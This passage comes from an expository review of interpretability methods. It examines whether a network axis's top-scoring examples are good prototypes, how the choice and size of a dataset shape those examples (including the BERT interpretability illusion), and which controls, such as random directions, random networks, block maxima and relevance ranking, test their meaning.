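where the sum runs over all 20 ordered pairs of different photographs. A model that guesses at random is therefore right 5% of the time. People disagree among themselves, so even a prediction based on the other participants' answers was right only 32.75% of the time.

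The most accurate combination was a prototype model, which represents a category by its centre, with representations from the transformer trained to classify ImageNet. It was right 15.3% of the time, but no combination significantly beat all the others, so the centre's advantage is not reliable. All 15 combinations made distinguishable predictions in simulations, so more data on each category could separate them. The experiment used only five photographs per category, so it also provides little evidence about distant extremes.

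The linear models were considerably better than the other two at assigning photographs to the correct category, but they had no such advantage in predicting typicality. Accurate classification is therefore weak evidence that a model gives its highest scores to a category's most typical members.

Battleday and colleagues had earlier compared category models on a related task, using 511,400 judgements in which people assigned 10,000 small photographs to one of ten categories, such as bird, cat or truck. In laboratory studies with simple artificial shapes, exemplar models had usually outperformed prototype models, since they can describe category boundaries of any shape. With photographs, the two did about equally well. Simulations suggested that this was partly due to the number of dimensions. A flat boundary between two category averages often cuts through a complicated category when the space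 has few dimensions, but it can usually separate the two categories when the space has many.

The best prototype and exemplar models also predicted human choices better than the classifier's probabilities did, especially for ambiguous photographs. This favours summaries based on a category's members over the classifier's linear score, but the comparison was not quite even. Battleday and colleagues had fitted the successful models to human choices, with a separate weight for each dimension. The simplest prototype model, which has no such weights, did not show the same benefit. Participants also had to choose the correct category for each photograph, not the best member of a category.

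Filus and Domańska (2025) studied a much wider range of networks, 42 in all, each trained on ImageNet. *What is the doggest dog* uses three methods to find prototypes of everyday categories and "anti-prototypes", their least typical members. One method depends on a random starting point, so their institute's code runs it 500 times for each network and category. The results were largely consistent across networks and with people's judgements. This suggests that typicality does not depend much on a network's design, but it may still depend on the data, since all the networks were trained on the same photographs.

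Huang, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Theory for Modeling Category Decision Boundaries in Visual Recognition*, taught people two categories of vertical lines that differed in length, then asked them to classify lines with lengths between the two categories. People's answers shifted when the training lines included more extreme lengths. A model fitted to the extremes predicted this shift better than models based on central tendency, and a second experiment with computer-drawn faces gave a similar result. However, the extremes that help to locate a boundary are the members closest to it. A top-scoring member is usually at the end of the category farthest from the boundary, so the finding isn't evidence that it is a better prototype.

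### Typical items in visual cortex

Brain scans can show whether typical items are central, distinctive or both. Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2016), in *Typicality sharpens category representations in object-selective cortex*, used eight categories (dogs, cats, birds, fish, cars, boats, planes and trains), each with eight subtypes. Online participants chose the more typical photograph from each pair they saw. Among planes, airliners ranked as most typical and gyrocopters as least. Iordan and colleagues then scanned volunteers as they viewed 16 photographs of each subtype, and analysed data from 11 of the volunteers.

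Iordan and colleagues measured activity in the lateral occipital complex, a brain region that responds more to objects than to scrambled images. A category's most typical subtype produced a pattern of activity closer to the category's average than its least typical subtype did. The result held when they left both subtypes out of the average, so it didn't come just from comparing a subtype with itself. Early visual areas showed no such difference. Simple image properties such as colour and edges didn't explain the result either, and for edge-like features the least typical subtypes were slightly closer to the average.

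The typical subtypes were also easier to tell apart from other categories. Iordan and colleagues split each category into its four most typical and four least typical subtypes. The gap between within-category and between-category similarity was larger for the typical half. When they placed a flat boundary between each pair of categories, the typical subtypes lay further from it on average. This is good support for Rosch and Mervis's prediction that the more central members of a category are also more distinct from other categories.

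This result is weaker support for using extreme examples as prototypes, because the study compared whole halves of a category. The four typical subtypes can lie further from the boundary on average even if the furthest photograph shows something strange. Iordan and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in part of the parietal lobe, where the less typical subtypes were easier to tell apart. They suggest that this region may help people categorise difficult cases.

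Ranking images by the overall strength of a response could give very different prototypes. *Investigating the neural effects of typicality and predictability*, another scanning study, found stronger responses to distinctive faces and chairs than to typical ones in every region it tested, including the lateral occipital complex. Sorting images by total activity in these regions would therefore probably put unusual faces and chairs at the top. The response may be stronger for these images because it reflects distance from the prototype. The two studies need not conflict, because Iordan and colleagues compared patterns with a correlation that ignores overall strength.

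### When an extreme item is also typical

An extreme item is likely to be typical when people judge the category by the property the axis measures. If they want bananas to be as yellow as possible, the yellowest banana is a good prototype, and it will lie at the end of an axis for yellowness. A class axis in a network may not measure that property, as the plantain and the spotted banana show. If people judge a category by overall resemblance to its members, as they seem to do for most common categories, typicality should peak partway along the axis.

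When a category has close rivals, its best examples lie further from its centre. A husky that looks very unlike a malamute may be a better example than one at the exact centre of the breed, particularly for someone learning to tell the two apart. The ranking then has to account for the malamute score, because the raw husky score can rise for both breeds. There is less reason to go beyond the centre when a category has no close rivals.

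Whether the top-scoring item is a good prototype also depends on the shape of the category. If members vary about equally in many dimensions, the top item is almost as close to the centre as any other, so it is a reasonable choice. If they vary much more along the chosen axis than in other directions, or if people pay particular attention to that axis, the top item may look bizarre, and a member one standard deviation above the mean is a safer choice than one three or four above it. To show a stranger what a husky looks like, it would be better to search only among photographs of huskies and choose one that scores above average but well below the maximum.

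## How the choice of dataset changes the examples and their apparent meaning

A search for the best husky can return only photographs in the collection, so a different collection may suggest a different name for the same axis. Isolating this effect requires keeping the axis fixed and changing only the items. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT, whereas Bao and colleagues' second axis changed along with the images.

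### One neuron, several meanings

They used four collections of text: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from Wikipedia as a whole, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of the special token that BERT adds to it. They did not retrain the model, so a given neuron was the same axis in every collection.

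Neuron 221 appears to have a clear but different meaning in each corpus. Its top Quora questions are about what a song means. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages begin with a date and describe an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In its top sentences from the novels, a character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these corpora could easily have assigned the neuron a single meaning with confidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

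They also tested whether the patterns were specific to neurons. Their two annotators saw top sentences for neurons, top sentences for random directions, and sentences chosen at random, without knowing which were which.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
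| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Sorting made a large difference, but it didn't matter whether the axis was a neuron or a random direction. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering on average 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

These samples are small, and the published percentages have no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. The effect of sorting is therefore well established, but the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points either way. The results for single corpora come from only 5 to 12 sets each, too few to compare corpora.

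Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the same thing for images eight years earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They sorted held-out images by single units and by random directions, using handwritten digits for one network and ImageNet photographs for AlexNet. The top images shared visible properties in both cases. For example, the top images for one random direction in the digit network were 2s with a loop at the lower left.

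Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning probably lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual units. Their evidence was a few rows of pictures that they judged by eye, with no counts and no blinded annotators. The comparison better supports a narrower conclusion, that looking at top images can't distinguish a unit from a random direction. Another test, such as switching the unit off, might still reveal a difference.

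### Why almost any direction gives a coherent list

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's space, similar sentences lie close together in that space, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Similar sentences have similar representations, which is enough to explain why random directions give coherent lists. If two sentences have representations of the same length, their scores across random directions each follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the scores equals the cosine of the angle between the representations. If one sentence scores 3.5 standard deviations above average on some direction, a close neighbour with a cosine of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 and about a 63% chance of scoring above 3. For an unrelated sentence, with a cosine of 0, the chance is about 0.1%. So when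 one question about a song reaches the top of a list, other questions about songs usually do too, whatever the direction.

A coherent list is therefore good evidence that the network represents similar items similarly, but not that it uses this particular axis, because nearly every axis would also produce a coherent list.

The pattern changes because the corpora occupy separate regions of the representation space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its representation with high accuracy. If the space were a map, questions might lie in the north and encyclopedia sentences in the south, with each subject forming a small, tight cluster.

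| Cluster | Corpus | Position (east, north) | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song meanings | Questions | (4, 3) | 4 | 0 |
| Job advice | Questions | (1, 5) | 1 | 3.4 |
| Algebra | Questions | (−4, 2) | −4 | 4 |
| Dated events | Encyclopedia | (4, −3) | 4 | −4.8 |
| Rivers | Encyclopedia | (1, −5) | 1 | −4.6 |
| Insects | Encyclopedia | (−3, −3) | −3 | −0.6 |

The axis (1, 0) points east. Its top sentences are about songs in one corpus and dated events in the other because those clusters lie furthest east, and the two subjects have nothing else in common. The other axis, which is arbitrary, seems to mean algebra in one corpus and insects in the other.

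Combining the corpora before sorting may hide the problem instead of solving it. On the second axis, the combined top ten would contain only algebra, so nobody would see the insects. This probably happens often in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations in pairs of corpora, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other, so a combined top ten would have left out the lower-scoring corpus.

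Defenders of top examples can also use those cases to argue that if one corpus produces much higher scores than another, its pattern is better evidence of what the axis represents. On this view, the "top" sentences of the lower-scoring corpus aren't really extreme. This argument doesn't apply where the two corpora's score ranges overlap.

### Concepts with and without a direction

The map also helps explain the three ways Bolukbasi and colleagues say a network may store a concept. For a global concept, moving in a certain direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences with that concept. For a dataset-level concept, this is true only in the region of one corpus. A local concept is a cluster, like the songs on the map, and no direction leads to steadily more of it.

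An axis can encode a global concept that its top examples don't reveal. Suppose that sentences on the map also get longer from west to east, in both halves. Sentence length is then a global concept on the eastward axis, but a person who reads the top ten questions will probably still name the axis after songs. If a direction combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences may include one for each concept and show no pattern.

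Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts without relying on top examples. They divided each corpus into five equal bands by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from band to band. They tested every neuron with each of 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. If the order of the bands were random, 1.7% of the neuron-token pairs would pass, but between 23% and 30% passed in a single corpus. Only 1.9% passed in all four, though chance alone would produce fewer than one in ten million if the corpora were independent.

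BERT therefore has some global directions, but only about one in fourteen of the relationships visible in one corpus holds in all the corpora. The tokens that passed most often were very common words such as "can", "is" and "was", so the clearest global directions seem to concern grammar or style more than subject matter. Sampling the whole range of scores can reveal these directions, which top examples can miss.

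Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether the patterns that annotators had seen came from local clusters. If a top sentence and the rest of its list belong to one cluster, the list should resemble the sentence's nearest neighbours in the full space. They compared the similarities between top sentences and their nearest neighbours with the similarities among the top sentences themselves. The overlap between the two distributions, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for lists in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

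They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local geometry. The direction of the difference supports this, but both overlaps are very small, so the test leaves most of the lists' structure unexplained. It also can't distinguish a local concept from a global one when a list has both. The better argument is that a global concept would have produced the same pattern in every corpus.

A few unusual sentences also appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in these lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Two neurons can seem to share a meaning because the same outliers top both lists. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10% of sentences, so it didn't depend on these outliers.

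The annotators added some noise. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, although annotators saw different sets. Any shared property counted as a pattern, so even ten unrelated sentences could show one.

### Coherent examples from untrained networks

If a random direction in a trained network gives coherent examples, an untrained network might give them too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. Another language model then labeled each feature from its top examples and used the label to judge which words in new passages activated the feature.

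In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, so the features did not need training. They did need consistent input. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of its word vectors, so that the same word never had the same vector twice, the labels performed at about the level of guessing. This shows that the result for random networks wasn't just due to a lenient judge.

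There is a simple reason why random weights can preserve patterns in the input. Suppose that an input vector x is a combination of a few concepts, with strengths z and directions D:

x = Dz

Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths z stay the same and only the directions change, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks may strengthen this kind of structure, but they left open which effect matters more in language models.

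Heap and colleagues did find one important difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A list of top examples that all contain the word "river" is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything, and a list that expresses one idea in many different words is considerably better evidence.

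In the smallest Pythia models, however, the labels worked clearly less well for random networks than for trained ones, as Bricken and colleagues had found earlier for one-layer models. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average label score does not show anything extra that sparse autoencoders might find in trained networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures across many methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, some brain regions appeared active by chance because so many locations were tested. The paper includes a similar small experiment with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of the network's activations were significantly correlated, at the usual 5% level, with whether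 a review was positive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a correction for the number of tests would remove that particular finding. But galleries of top examples have the same weakness and rarely include such a correction. A researcher who looks at 400 axes and publishes the 20 clearest has selected for coherence, so readers learn little from the gallery about the other 380. In the paper's more serious cases, an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

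Randomising parts of the sparse autoencoder while keeping the language model trained gives more mixed results. Each feature has one vector that computes its score and another that adds the feature back when the autoencoder reconstructs the representation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started the reconstruction vectors at random values and kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. A language model wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 of its top examples, and a second model used the labels to sort 100 passages into activating and non-activating. The second model sorted passages correctly 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder.

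That result is less relevant to top examples than it sounds, because only the scoring vectors determine which examples rank highest, and these were learned. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the scoring vectors at random values, only about 30% of the features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time (guessing would be right 50% of the time). Unlike in the BERT study, random axes did much worse than learned ones.

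The difference may arise because the BERT annotators saw only the top ten sentences, while Korznikov and colleagues included passages that activated the feature at various strengths. A random direction may well have coherent examples at the very top and unrelated ones below. If so, examples from the whole range of scores would distinguish learned axes from random ones better than top examples do. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because sparse autoencoder features are also a different kind of axis from BERT's neurons.

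### Two photo collections, two labels

The choice of dataset matters for images too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labelled its units with NetDissect, which automatically matches a unit's strongest activity to objects people have outlined. They used two datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

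Both collections produced a label for 123 units. The labels were very different for 69 of these in the appendix's full list, although the main text gives the number as 60. For example, one unit was labeled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

Polysemantic units don't explain most of this disagreement. If a unit responded to both pool tables and horses, both labels would be correct. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units matched both assigned concepts well enough to pass NetDissect's threshold.

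Pascal and ADE20k contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The available labels also limit the results, because the method can't return a concept that nobody outlined in the images.

Some labels were also poor matches. NetDissect scores a label by dividing the area where the unit's activity and the concept overlap by the total area that either covers, and it accepts any score above 0.04. One unit matched "tent" at 0.042 in ADE20k and "bus" at 0.279 in Pascal, which suggests that "bus" is the better label. In other cases, two labels may each partly describe the same property. For example, a unit labelled "washer" in one dataset and "bicycle" in the other might respond to large circles.

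The study is strong evidence that automatic labels depend on the dataset, but somewhat weaker evidence about what a person would conclude from the top photographs. A person who saw washing machines and bicycle wheels together could notice that both have circular parts, which an automatic method with a fixed list of objects might miss.

When researchers learn an axis from a dataset, the choice of dataset can also change the axis itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear detector for each of 32 concepts in each of two datasets. The detectors worked well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.04, so the two axes for a concept such as "chair" could be almost unrelated. When features are correlated, many different directions can separate the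 same items, so it is risky to assume that any one of them is the one the network uses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and they suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained only the classifier's last layer to reproduce its original predictions, using images from one probe dataset at a time. The retrained layer matched the original predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Neither dataset therefore covers everything the classifier learned from its training photographs, but ADE20k comes closer.

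### How much the corpus and the draw affect label scores

Even within one corpus, the examples depend on which part a researcher searches. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much this and other factors contribute to differences in the scores of labels for sparse autoencoder features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varies the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the label, the label's wording and the design of the autoencoder.

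The corpus and the draw mattered most on most measures. In one measure, a language model predicts a feature's activation on each token from the label. In Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in this score, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. In another, the model predicts which passages activate the feature at all. In Apertus, the corpus accounted for 50% of the variation in that score, and the design for 11%. A study that uses one corpus and one draw may therefore find one autoencoder easier to interpret than another mostly because of the text it happened to use.

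This did not show in the average scores. On the second measure, Pythia's average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while individual features' scores rose or fell a lot. On most measures, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

Some of the dependence on the corpus may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on code and on encyclopedia articles. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* addresses this by reporting that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both broad collections of general text. This is convincing for those two corpora, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between Wikipedia and code is noise.

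These figures describe scores for labels that a language model wrote from top examples, so they don't measure how much the examples changed. Rewording a label usually had little effect on the two measures above, which suggests that the examples are an important source of the instability. But labels from different draws and corpora remained similar in meaning, at least by an automatic measure of text similarity, so a feature's apparent meaning may have changed less than its score did.

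The method can also make scores look unstable when features hardly differ. It measures reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, reliability is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0225) = 0.1. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.30, the same noise would give a reliability of 0.8. Low reliability means that a researcher can't rank the features with confidence, but the noise may still be small in absolute terms. The study also used only one layer of each model and one judge.

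### Several datasets and a random-direction control

A label that holds in only one corpus can still be correct for that corpus. If a hospital wants to know what a feature does when a model reads medical notes, the top examples from medical notes are the right ones to look at. The label becomes misleading when someone states it without naming the corpus, or relies on it after the model's inputs have changed. Yao and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, AlexNet's training set. This fits the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues, but leaves open whether the axes would look the same in another collection.

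To support a claim about more than one dataset, a researcher can name the axis using one dataset, then sort each of the others separately along the axis and check whether the name still fits. A larger dataset may also help, but only if it adds new kinds of items. Each control in this table replaces a different part of the procedure.

| Control | What changes | If the examples still look coherent |
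|---|---|---|
| Random items | No sorting | Viewers find patterns in almost anything |
| Random direction | The axis | Most axes in this layer give coherent examples |
| Random network | The weights | Coherence doesn't require training |
| Another dataset | The items | The name holds up only if the pattern is the same |

The random-direction control takes little extra compute, because the network has already processed every item and only the sorting has to be repeated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a closely related control, which rotates the whole representation at random, and notes that this kind of test needs few repetitions. With 20 random directions, blind annotators could rate the coherence of 21 lists, one from the real axis and one from each random direction. If the real axis had no advantage, its list would rank first 1 time in 21, or 4.8% of the time.

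Random directions can produce overlapping lists of examples when one dimension varies much more than the others. If one of 768 dimensions had 30 times the spread of each of the others, it would typically account for about half of the variation in scores on a random direction, since 30² / (30² + 767) = 54%. Many of the 20 lists would then contain the same items. Rescaling the dimensions to equal spread before drawing the directions avoids this, but the comparison is then with directions in the rescaled space.

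An axis that fails the control may still matter to the network. Failing means only that its list of examples is no more coherent than the lists for other axes, so evidence that the axis matters has to come from another source, such as the effect of changing its activation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, so a researcher looking only for ideas can reasonably start from ten photographs and no controls.

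## How dataset size and the number of examples shown change the selection

Suppose a researcher searches N items of one kind, such as ImageNet photographs, and shows the k most extreme. How extreme these examples are depends mainly on the fraction k/N. The top 10 of 1,000 items and the top 10,000 of 1,000,000 are about equally extreme, since both are the highest 1%. If k stays at nine while N grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the selection narrows from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.001%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the nine rises from 2.7 to 4.5 standard deviations above the mean.

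### How far out the top item lies

The highest score tends to rise with N because every extra item is another chance to beat the record. For normally distributed scores, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for its expected value, in standard deviations above the mean:

(0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

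| N | Expected top score | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The simpler expression √(2 ln N) is a rough guide for large N and is still 0.4 to 0.5 too high at these sizes. But it shows how slowly the value grows, since doubling it requires raising N to the fourth power.

The top score grows faster with N when the distribution of scores has a heavier tail. If scores follow an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 standard deviations to the top score, which rises from 6.5 standard deviations above the mean at N = 1,000 to 13.4 at N = 1,000,000. If the share of items above a score s falls as 1/s³, each tenfold increase multiplies the top score by about 2.2. In that case, a few items lie far beyond all the others, and a single new item can change the top of the list. If scores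 have a ceiling, as cosines do at 1, many items in a large dataset may nearly tie for first place.

For a sparse autoencoder feature, most scores are zero, so the number of items that activate it matters more than N. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* draws the examples for its labels from about 500,000 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 100 has about 5,000 activations there, so its top ten are the strongest 0.2%. If a feature is active on only one token in 10,000, it has about 50 activations, and the top ten are the strongest 20%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* requires only one sufficiently strong activation per feature, so some of its labels rest on fewer than ten sentences.

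### How a small minority can fill the list

Suppose that 99% of the items in a dataset have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% have scores with a standard deviation of 2. Both groups have a mean of 0. The share of all items that score above a threshold t is

0.99 · P(Z > t) + 0.01 · P(Z > t/2)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The second term uses t/2 because the minority's scores are twice as spread out. At t = 3, ordinary items contribute 0.99 × 0.00135 = 0.00134 and the minority contributes 0.01 × 0.0668 = 0.00067, so one item in three above this threshold belongs to the minority.

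| Threshold | Ordinary items per million | Minority items per million | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,523 | 1,587 | 7% |
| 3 | 1,336 | 668 | 33% |
| 4 | 31 | 228 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 62 | 99.5% |

In a dataset of 1,000 items, the top nine all score about 2.4 or higher, and about one of them comes from the minority. With 10,000 items, the cutoff for the top nine rises to about 3.3, and about five of them come from the minority. With 1,000,000 items, the cutoff is about 6.2, and practically all nine come from the minority.

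The larger dataset has made the selection less representative, although the axis and the mix of items are unchanged. Someone who sees the nine items selected from the million would probably name the axis after whatever distinguishes the minority, even though 93% of the items that score above 2 are ordinary.

Something like this happened in BERT, where Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the most isolated 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. If the scores were normally distributed, a 1% minority with only about 1.45 times the spread of the others would be enough to produce that figure in a corpus of that size.

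When a minority of items takes over the top of the list, a larger dataset makes the list cleaner if those items contain the concept and more misleading if they are oddities. In the datasets of Goldberg and colleagues, very high scores usually came from tokens that belonged to the concept. A reader can't distinguish the two cases from the scores alone, but looking at the items somewhat below the top may help.

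More data can also help by adding variety. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained to recognise bird species. The top examples often showed whole birds of one species, which share many properties, so it was hard to tell which property mattered. Adding ImageNet photographs to the search made the top examples more varied and the relevant property easier to name. One channel (feature map) evidently responded to small dots and another to a red spot.

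A larger dataset does not help if it contains no examples of the category. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, that seems to respond to Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the unit's top ImageNet photographs suggest a different category, and so would the top photographs from a larger sample of similar images.

### Taking the top item of each block

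When Bykov and colleagues select real examples, they use a rule that stops the examples from becoming more extreme as the dataset grows. (They reserve the name DORA for the version of their analysis that uses synthetic images and no dataset.) The rule splits the dataset into n blocks of d items each and keeps the highest-scoring item of every block:

s_t = argmax over x in block t of s(x)

The block size d sets how extreme the examples are, because each one is the highest of d scores. The number of blocks sets how many examples there are. If the dataset doubles and d stays the same, the researcher gets twice as many examples, but they are no more extreme than before. If a single block contains the whole dataset, the only example is the highest-scoring item in the dataset.

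The next table applies this to 50,000 items. Its last column shows how many of the selected items would come from the minority in the mixture above.

| Block size d | Number of blocks | Expected top score (normal scores) | Share from the minority (mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 7% |
| 500 | 100 | 3.0 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 3.9 | 91% |

On any one dataset, the result may not differ much from an ordinary top-scoring list of the same length. With 100 blocks of 500, each block has a 37% chance of containing none of the overall top 100 (0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so about 63 of the 100 selected items are also in the ordinary top 100, and the rest score lower.

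Bykov and colleagues tested which number and size of blocks work best for the class logits of ResNet18. They compared classes in the same way as the husky and the malamute, then checked whether classes that seemed similar also had related names. Using more blocks generally improved the agreement between the two, and the best block size was only 50. This suggests that examples with moderately high scores can be more informative than the most extreme ones.

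A block of 50 photographs is usually too small to contain a prototype of a given class. The test used 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class, so a random block of 50 has only a 5% chance of containing a husky. Most of the photographs selected for "husky" must therefore show something else, probably other dogs. They are useful for finding out which classes resemble huskies, but not as prototypes of a husky. A block would need about 3,000 photographs to have a 95% chance of containing a husky.

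The blocks must also be random samples. If a file lists photographs by class, one block may contain only huskies and another only teapots, so a researcher should shuffle the items before dividing them into blocks.

A fixed threshold is a simpler way to separate how extreme the examples are from how many there are. La Rosa and colleagues describe earlier methods that select every item whose activation exceeds a given value. The number of such items grows with N, but their typical score doesn't, and a researcher can display a random few. MaxAct*, a labelling method that *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses for comparison, similarly draws 15 examples at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. In the mixture with N = 1,000,000, about half of the top 1,000 are ordinary items, so 15 random draws would include seven or eight of them, whereas the top 15 would include practically none. A pool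 of 1,000 still becomes more extreme as the dataset grows, but a pool defined as the top 0.1% would not.

### Ranking by relevance to the output

A photograph can activate a unit strongly without the unit contributing to the network's answer. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose ranking photographs by the unit's relevance, meaning its contribution to the score of a chosen class. Their method starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. If unit i has activation a_i and connects to unit j in the next layer with weight w_ij, it receives

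R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where z_j is the total input to unit j. Each unit thus passes its relevance back in proportion to what the earlier units contributed to it.

Suppose two units feed a third with weights 1 and −1, and the third outputs zero when its total input is negative. Photograph P activates the two units at 10 and 12. The total is −2, so the third unit outputs zero and no relevance flows back. Photograph Q activates them at 6 and 2, for a total of 4. If the third unit's relevance is also 4, the first unit receives (6/4) × 4 = 6. P is therefore the first unit's top example by activation, but Q is its top example by relevance.

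Choosing examples by relevance instead of activation can change a unit's apparent meaning. One channel in VGG-16 had brightly coloured cars and coarse-textured vegetables as its top photographs by activation. Its top classes by relevance were alligators, limousines and crocodiles, which tend to be grey. The channel had the second-largest share of the layer's relevance, 5.1%, in the top photograph by relevance, which showed an alligator. It ranked 27th, with 0.8%, in the top photograph by activation, which showed an ambulance.

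The photographs that activated another channel most strongly included spider webs and whiskers, which suggested that the channel responds to thin white lines. The photographs ranked highest by relevance mostly showed lettering. This led Achtibat and colleagues to discover that ImageNet photographs of safes, whistles, mops and several other things contain similar watermarks, and that the network uses them as evidence for those classes.

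Both names for this channel are reasonable, since "thin white lines" describes what activates it and "lettering" describes what the network mainly uses it for. Ranking by relevance is better for finding false cues in a classifier, while ranking by activation more directly shows what an axis encodes. Relevance also depends on which output the researcher chooses to explain, so the same unit can have a different list of top examples for each class. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both rankings.

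A channel has an activation at every position in the image, so the researcher also has to combine these into one score. Adding them up favours patterns that cover a large area, while taking the highest favours small ones. Images can be ranked by the sum or the highest value of either activation or relevance. For one channel, three of these four rankings selected maritime scenes, but the highest activation mostly selected the legs of long-haired dogs. For a channel that responded to bow ties and neckties, the sum of activations was the exception and selected round orange things.

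### How much two lists should overlap

Repeating the search on part of the data and counting how many examples reappear is a less informative test than it seems, because the result depends mainly on how much data the samples share. If two researchers each take a random 80% of the same dataset, an item on one researcher's list has an 80% chance of being in the other's sample, so their lists will share about 80% of their items, or slightly less when the lists are short. This is true for any axis, meaningful or random, provided there are few ties. If the dataset is instead split into two halves with no items in common, the lists will not overlap, even if both consist entirely of trumpets.

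Checking whether the lists show the same property is more informative. Yao and colleagues in effect did this when they recovered nearly the same axes from the next fifty photographs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to automatic labels. It repeatedly resamples the probe dataset with replacement, runs the same labelling method on each sample and records the label. A unit's label is stable if it is the same for nearly every sample. The samples all come from one dataset, though, so a stable label may still change in a different collection.

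Achtibat and colleagues kept the photographs fixed and changed the ranking rule. For each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, they measured the average overlap between a channel's top 8 photographs under one rule and its top 8 under another, then did the same for the top 32. Switching between the sum and the highest value changed lists based on relevance less than lists based on activation. The activation and relevance lists overlapped most when both used sums, but the overlap was still below 0.3.

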